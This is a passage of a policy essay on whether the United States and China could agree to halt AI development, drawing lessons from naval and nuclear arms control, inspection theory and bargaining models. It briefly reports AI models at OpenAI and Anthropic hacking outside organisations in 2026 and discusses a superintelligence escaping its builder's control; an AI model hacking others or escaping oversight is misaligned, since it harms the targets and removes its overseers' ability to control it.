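| Land-based missiles, frozen at | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile tubes, existing | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile tubes, maximum if older launchers went | 710 | 950 |

The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States led in both. American missiles were beginning to carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. According to Cameron, the administration expected to have about 3,200 such warheads when the five-year freeze expired. A separate treaty limited missile defences.

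Soviet leaders wanted to use their new strength to gain recognition as equals, and to stop American missile defences. Nixon wanted to stop a Soviet build-up that Congress would not pay to match, since funding for his missile defence system had passed the Senate by a single vote. "We must see that the gap is not widened on the other side," he wrote to his adviser Henry Kissinger. Like Britain in 1921, he signed partly because he expected to lose ground.

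Historians disagree about what the Americans wanted. In the older account, both sides sought stability by keeping each other vulnerable to retaliation. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how recent scholars, including Maurer, challenge this view and think Washington was competing for advantage. Maurer quotes Defense Secretary Melvin Laird telling Nixon that American technological capability "far outstrips the Soviet Union", so a limit on numbers would move the contest to accuracy and warheads. Cameron accepts much of this, but also stresses the need to reassure allies and satisfy a public tired of the Vietnam War. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* argues that the agreement spurred the arms race.

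On any of these accounts, the race continued in whatever the treaty did not count. If an AI treaty limited chips and training runs, the race would most likely continue through better methods. MIRI's draft treaty includes a research ban for this reason, but inspectors would find that ban much harder to check than a limit on hardware.

US–Soviet arms talks failed in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Maurer thinks Soviet leaders would not sign away equality, especially after their humiliation over Cuba, and that rough parity later made agreements look fair. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit spy satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's silos without inspectors. Parity and satellites arrived in the same few years, so comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot separate their effects.

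### What inspectors see

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals could save money by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce, but seldom do because inspections would reveal too much. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, since a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons may also find out how to attack it.

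In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. A deal has to meet two conditions:

1. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it does not pay.
2. They must not learn so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build more weapons, than to keep the deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal gives the two states 6 points more in total than no deal, and that secretly arming would gain the cheating state 10 points. A state loses 0.1 points for each round it spends arming, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of succeeding in any round, the formulas require a 15% chance of detecting it in that round. If its chance of success is 40%, they require a 42% chance of detection. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 30% chance of detection, a treaty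 can cover only the slower programme.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. They treat the cost of inspectors as trivial next to the cost of arming, which seems right for missiles but is unproven for AI. In Gan's model of a halt, governments eventually refuse to pay for enough monitoring.

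Their historical evidence fits the theory well. The Washington treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could easily follow the work. Attempts to limit aircraft failed because civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and Britain refused the inspections that might have solved this problem. Its ministers feared that inspections would reveal Britain's weakness. If France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", they worried, it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

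Iraq also obstructed inspectors after 1991, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact infiltrated the inspection teams.

A 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles shows how negotiators can verify a ban while limiting what inspectors learn. The Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such visits themselves. The final agreement relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

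Trachtenberg (2025) offers a rival theory in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that talks fail because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman also doubt that a desire for superiority can block a deal, since a state that wants to be ahead should want to get there cheaply. Their argument is persuasive when both sides agree about who would end up ahead, but in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about that.

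### When one side has more to hide

By this theory, a secretive state has more to fear from inspection than an open state does. In a country with a free press and privately owned factories, much of what an inspector would notice is already public. That describes the United States better than China, which suggests that Beijing would be more reluctant to admit inspectors. During the Cold War, the Soviets usually resisted inspections and the Americans usually asked for them.

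But in AI the leading state has the more valuable technical secrets. A Chinese inspector who learned how an American company trained its best model could save Chinese companies months of work, so Americans have reason to fear losing their lead. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would learn less about training, but might find smuggled chips, military projects or a good target. The inspector might also discover that China was further behind than it had claimed, which could make Washington less willing to compromise. The Chinese therefore have reason to fear exposing their weakness, as the British did.

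This is a reason to prefer inspections that, like the sensor in the missile factory, don't reveal too much: they would count chips and arithmetic operations without showing the code. Plan A's open research would also leave inspectors less to steal, but the United States would lose its lead in methods.

A ban on new data centres would be easier to check than a ban on training. Like a battleship, a large data centre is big and slow to build, and it is visible from space, so rivals could check for new ones largely from outside. A ban on training would need people or devices inside existing data centres, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, much as an aircraft factory can build civilian or military planes.

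Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been easy to verify but ruinous for the economy. Forethought's proposal to stop building data centres and chip factories is a milder version of the same idea.

### China's refusal

China's absence from US–Russian nuclear limits is the closest parallel in one respect, because China would also have to sign an AI halt. Washington would like to cap China's arsenal before it grows much further. The National Interest quotes an older estimate of about 300 Chinese missile silos under construction, more than Russia operates. Freezing all three arsenals would leave China far behind. An equal ceiling near the American level would let China build several times as many warheads as it has now before the limit had any effect, so Washington would gain little.

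Secrecy probably adds to the difficulty, because a country with a few hundred warheads is less able than one with thousands to reveal where many of them are and still expect enough to survive an attack. Cameron adds that China's strength lies mainly in its economy and conventional forces, so talks about nuclear weapons leave out most of what concerns it. McGuire thinks part of the explanation is that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Chinese strategists are also generally suspicious of arms control.

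This is good evidence that Beijing will not accept a low limit merely because a stronger rival asks, but it is weaker evidence about an AI halt. China can refuse nuclear limits at little risk because a modest arsenal already deters attack and China is free to build more. If AI gave the leader a decisive advantage, the country in second place would have no such protection, and waiting could be much more dangerous.

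Weaker states sometimes accept an inferior position. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed to do without nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. According to Cameron, they valued the security of knowing their neighbours wouldn't have the bomb either, and a vague promise of disarmament made their second-class status easier to accept. But India, Pakistan, Brazil, Israel and South Africa refused to sign, and China did not endorse the treaty for decades. The countries with the most to gain from a bomb were the hardest to persuade, and China is in the same position with AI.

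### How far the comparison goes

The Washington treaty was signed despite a wide gap between the parties, so a wide gap does not make agreement impossible. But these few famous cases are not enough to estimate how often a gap prevents agreement, because governments that never open talks leave historians little to compare. Several causes also changed together in most of the cases, which makes the effect of the gap hard to isolate.

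The negotiators of 1922 and 1972 could count what they were limiting. Ships have a measurable tonnage and missile silos are visible from orbit, so a ratio such as 5:3 had a definite meaning. Nobody can write a ratio of AI ability into a treaty, because the measured ratio depends on which test is used. Inspectors can count compute, but better methods would produce more ability from the same amount, weakening a fixed limit much faster than better guns could weaken a limit on tonnage.

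The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is that a superintelligence might escape its builder's control. Truman could fear a Soviet bomb without fearing his own, so his monopoly was worth keeping. A president who thinks American companies might lose control of a superintelligence has a reason to stop that Truman lacked. The nearest precedent is fallout from nuclear tests, which harmed the testing country's own people and caused public alarm that helped produce the 1963 test ban. But the superpowers could move their tests underground and keep improving their weapons. With superintelligence, the system that threatens its builder is also the one the builder wants, and there may be no safe place to keep building it.

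## When is a bargain easiest to reach?

People disagree about when to press for a deal between the United States and China to limit AI. Some would bargain when the two countries are nearly level, others when the American lead is so wide that Beijing gives up hope of closing it. Others argue for signing early, before anyone can tell who will win. A fourth view, drawn mostly from the Cuban missile crisis, is that governments will do little until something frightens them. Each view makes a prediction that could in principle be tested against events.

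| When to bargain | Why it should work | What should happen if the view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Near parity | Neither side can count on winning | Talks make most progress when Chinese models draw close |
| Wide and growing American lead | Beijing stops hoping to catch up and starts to fear American AI | Beijing accepts real limits after chip controls tighten, and not before |
| Before the winner is clear | A certain share is worth more than a gamble | Terms get harder to agree as one side's odds improve |
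| After a shock | Fear of AI outweighs fear of the rival | Agreements follow a serious accident, whatever the gap |

### Nearly level

The argument that a bargain is easiest to reach at parity comes from Goldstein and Salib's footrace analogy, in which two evenly matched runners do best to call off the race. But evenly matched rivals would have very little time to catch each other cheating, so they might sign a deal easily and then struggle to keep it.

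It is also unclear how the two countries should become equal. In the May 2026 essay on talks with China, McGuire considers having Washington deliberately let China catch up by loosening its chip controls, then hope that Beijing signs an agreement, keeps it and does not use its new AI against the United States. He rejects this as gambling American security on China's goodwill. That is a good objection to loosening the controls first, because Washington would have little left to offer in negotiations. It is weaker against a treaty that lets China catch up under a common ceiling, since China would get that benefit only by signing.

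Parity also depends on whether people measure models or compute. When Kimi K3 came out in July, a negotiator waiting for parity could have thought that it had arrived, or that it was many years away.

### Widening the lead on purpose

McGuire wants to do the opposite. He argues for "maximum pressure", meaning much tighter export controls together with a narrow dialogue on safety that leaves the controls off the agenda. His argument runs as follows:

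1. While China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating, no effective agreement is possible.
2. The United States can change this by closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy American chips, rent them through the cloud, smuggle them, or make their own with American equipment. The lead would then grow from eight months to 18 or 24.
3. Beijing would see a wide and rapidly growing gap, and would regard American AI as a profound risk to its security.
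4. It would then want negotiations, because even modest limits on American AI would be in its interest.
5. It would keep the agreement, because superior American models would help Washington to detect cheating and punish it.

McGuire does not show how he gets to 18 or 24 months, but the time needed can be roughly estimated. If tighter controls halved the pace of Chinese progress, the lag would grow by half a month every month. Starting from May 2026, it would take 20 months to reach an 18-month lag (January 2028) and 32 months to reach a 24-month lag (January 2029). Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, reaching those lags would take 10 and 16 months. American companies would be advancing at full speed all this time. Someone who thinks, as Amodei did in September, that AI agents could take over the internet within a year cannot wait for maximum pressure to work.

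Chip controls also do not restrict distillation, which is one way Chinese companies stay close. McGuire lists it among China's methods, but he bases his estimate of the longer lead on the controls.

His claim about Beijing's reaction has some support from the footrace calculations, in which a country with a 5% chance of winning should accept almost any halt. But instead of signing, a frightened government can steal more, prepare to sabotage American data centres, or pour money into its own chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can legally buy, because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). If he is right about the orders, Beijing would rather make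 worse chips than depend on Washington for better ones, and tighter controls may strengthen that preference.

The largest weakness in the argument is that McGuire explains why China would want to negotiate with a rival two years ahead, but not why the United States would agree to limit itself. A leader with a 95% chance of winning expects to gain from racing unless it fears losing control of its own AI. McGuire's fifth step has the same weakness, since China would comply out of fear of American reprisals, but nothing comparable would make the United States comply.

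This matters less for the agreements McGuire has in mind. He gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, which would threaten both countries. Washington could accept rules against releasing models that could help make such a weapon while giving up little of its lead. A halt would require it to give up far more, so maximum pressure could make Beijing ready to accept a halt at the point when Washington no longer needed one.

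### Before anyone knows who will win

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will hold power afterwards. They call this uncertainty the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it. The United States and China could agree in advance that whichever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both would sign, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

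This works only if the first 20% is worth more to a government than the last 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is its square root, so that 100% is worth 1 and 25% is worth one half. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country with an even chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 25% rather than race. The same rule gives the smallest share each side should accept at other odds.

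| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Left over to bargain with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | nothing |

The room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. But it shrinks slowly, and some remains even when one side has a 95% chance of winning. The calculation also shows that the room depends on the odds rather than the date. Signing early helps because the odds tend to be more even early on, so two countries that were level in 2035 would have more room for a deal than an unequal pair in 2026.

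MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to a wide lead too. A leader could promise to share power and benefits with the countries behind it, which would then stop racing. It could also use its lead to go slowly through the most dangerous period. They expect AI to create so much wealth that a guaranteed 80% of it would be much better than an 80% chance of getting all of it.

That argument is persuasive for wealth, which could grow until even a small share made everyone rich, but less so for power over a rival, which does not grow with the economy. A government that valued each percentage point of power equally would have no reason to prefer a certain share to a gamble with the same expected share. With an 80% chance of winning, it would demand at least 80% and its rival would demand at least 20%, so neither could gain from a deal. A government that cared only about being first would prefer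 the gamble. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead could mean that he would give up a great deal to avoid losing, which favours a deal, or that he would accept no result except winning.

The race continues under a sharing agreement, but the agreement could still make a halt easier by making defeat less terrible, as Roussel and colleagues' model predicts. The main difficulty is enforcing the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has any incentive to share, and they call making such promises credible "very challenging". They hope that AI will help. For example, if outsiders could verify that a model follows a published description of how it should behave, other countries would know better how threatening it was. Nobody can yet verify this for today's models, let alone for a superintelligence.

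### Promises from a rising power

Scholars of war have long studied this difficulty. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Usually there is some settlement both would prefer, but one may be unable to trust the other to stick to it. A country that is growing stronger can promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival can foresee this and may choose to fight while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large and rapid shift in power lies behind several apparently different explanations of war. The rising country would gladly compensate its rival for accepting the shift, but it cannot transfer enough at once to make up for what the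 rival will lose later.

Neither article is about AI, but a halt can create the same problem. In the footrace payoffs, winning is worth 100 points, losing −300 and a halt 0, so a country gains by racing only if its chance of winning is above 75%. Suppose the leading country would win a race today 70% of the time. Racing is then worth −20 to the leader and −180 to the follower, so both should want a halt. Now suppose chip factories keep working during the halt, and after ten years the follower would win a new race 80% of the time.

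- In year ten, the follower gains 20 points by breaking the halt, so it breaks it.
- The leader, which now has a 20% chance, expects −220.
- The leader foresees this in year one. It compares −20 from racing now with −220 from racing later, and races now.

The follower loses 180 points because nobody believes its promise. It would be better off if it could weaken itself, for instance by accepting a limit on its chips that held its chance of winning a new race to 70%. It would then have no reason to break the halt, and the leader could safely sign. The example ignores the value of the ten quiet years, but it shows why a limit on chipmaking that looks like a penalty on China could make an agreement possible. China would still need some compensation for the limit, or the halt would look like the trap that Chinese commentators describe.

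Outside a treaty, the rising side may be the United States, because its compute advantage has not yet had its full effect on its models. In that case, Beijing is the government that cannot trust a promise. Under maximum pressure, it would be asked to rely on the restraint of a country pulling further ahead every month, and its incentive to sabotage the American effort would be strongest before the gap became too wide to close. Katzke and Futerman's fear that a race to superintelligence would provoke an attack reflects the same problem.

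Expected changes in the gap can therefore matter more than its present size. Suppose China is seven months behind. A freeze signed today would fix the lag at seven months. If Chinese leaders expect it to be three months in two years' time, they should wait and freeze it then. If they expect it to be 20, they should sign at once. The leading state should reason the other way round, and a deal depends on how the two forecasts combine:

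| | Washington expects its lead to grow | Washington expects its lead to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing expects to catch up** | Both prefer to wait | Washington wants a freeze now, Beijing waits |
| **Beijing expects to fall behind** | Beijing wants a freeze now, Washington waits | Both want a freeze now |

Britain in 1922 and Nixon in 1972 both signed arms control agreements partly because they expected to lose ground. In 2026, most public statements suggest that neither the US nor China expects to. American officials and analysts point to compute and expect their lead to hold or widen, while Chinese commentators point to benchmarks that show it closing. Both sides could sincerely believe their forecasts, and as long as they do, each has a reason to put off a freeze. Most of the debate in both countries is about the current size of the gap, which would not change that by itself.

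Powell's point about speed is a better reason to act early than the veil of ignorance. If power shifts gradually, negotiators can adjust the terms, offering a little more each year. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the balance could change within months, too fast for negotiators to rewrite a treaty. Both sides would then have the strongest reasons to race or attack just when a halt was most urgent.

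### Waiting for a scare

McGuire's remaining option is to leave policy as it is and wait for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis. He rejects it because it relies on a disaster bad enough to change Beijing's mind. Superintelligence makes waiting riskier, because a loss of control serious enough to frighten everyone might also leave no one able to negotiate.

Smaller scares came in the summer of 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published in early September by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, treated them as an opening. It argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other as long as both understand what losing control of AI would mean. Beijing has its own reason for concern, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the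 Communist Party's rule.

The report describes a post by China's state broadcaster as a somewhat hopeful sign. Many people read the post as Beijing's conditions for talks. It asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks American law already goes much of the way towards meeting the second demand. Illinois, for example, will require outside audits of frontier AI companies from January 2028.

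On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to the report, this is a prediction about China, so Chinese cooperation could in theory change it. Washington has not tested it by offering a binding mutual pause.

The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September talks: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents about losing control of AI. The governments announced the channel and a general dialogue on risks and benefits, which could eventually cover some of the other proposals.

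This is only weak evidence against the shock theory, because even after the Cuban missile crisis the superpowers took nine months to sign the test ban. The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and nine months after it would be April 2027.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

| Meeting | What had changed since the last one | What they agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | | To set up a dialogue between the governments |
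| Washington, September | Kimi K3, the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei's call to slow down | Regular rounds of the dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | New American rules against renting chips abroad | According to the Americans, that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, and that some "joint guardrails" were needed |

*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the May summit as an attempt by Beijing to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. In late July, a week after Kimi K3 came out, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was ready to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

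Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue first met in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. McGuire and Sheehan had both wanted bargaining over chip controls kept out of the dialogue. Trade officials routinely bargain over tariffs and technology, so the setting invites that bargaining.

The September summit made the dialogue regular. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI of every kind, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is a forum about AI in general, and its name does not show that the governments have begun to negotiate over superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China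 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). The US Commerce Department then closed one of the chip loopholes on McGuire's list on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang 2026) reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that sellers need extra licences to send chips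 to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent called the understanding on military decisions one of the main achievements of the trip and said it had "nothing to do with competition". Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place.

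None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, how much compute it uses for training or how capable its models may become, and none lets one country inspect the other's data centres. Sheehan wrote in July that binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now". He recommends what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two exchange testing methods. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. A dialogue and an incident channel fit that approach well, but they would help little with a halt beyond giving some practice to the officials who might one day negotiate it.

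### Why the year cannot decide between the theories

The record offers some support for each theory. Talks went further after Kimi K3 narrowed the gap, which fits the case for parity, and after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits the case for shocks. Both happened in July, so it is unclear from the September results which mattered, if either did. McGuire can argue that Beijing signed only what required no sacrifice, as he predicted for a country that still hoped to catch up. Someone who favours an early deal can argue that the two governments are wasting the best years for one.

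The timetable is another problem. Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September at the May state dinner, and CSIS already expected the two to meet four times that year. They would therefore have met in September and had something to announce even if Moonshot had never released Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes other reasons for them to get along: a trade truce both wanted to protect, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and Trump's need for farm sales after his party's midterm losses.

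Maximum pressure was not properly tested either. Washington approved large sales of AI chips to China before it tightened the rules on renting them, and any effect of the new rule on Chinese models would take many months to appear. If Beijing becomes more willing to accept limits in 2028, that would support McGuire's argument better than any evidence from 2026 can, although several other things will have changed by then.

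The most basic difficulty is that the outcome hardly varied. All four theories are about when governments will accept an agreement that requires real sacrifice, but in 2026 the two governments made only agreements that required little. A hotline is easy to agree to whether the two countries are at parity or far apart, and whether or not there has been a shock. Only a serious offer of a halt, or of another limit that required real sacrifice, could show which conditions make a government more likely to accept.

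Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce expires on 10 January, so tariffs will probably take up much of their time.
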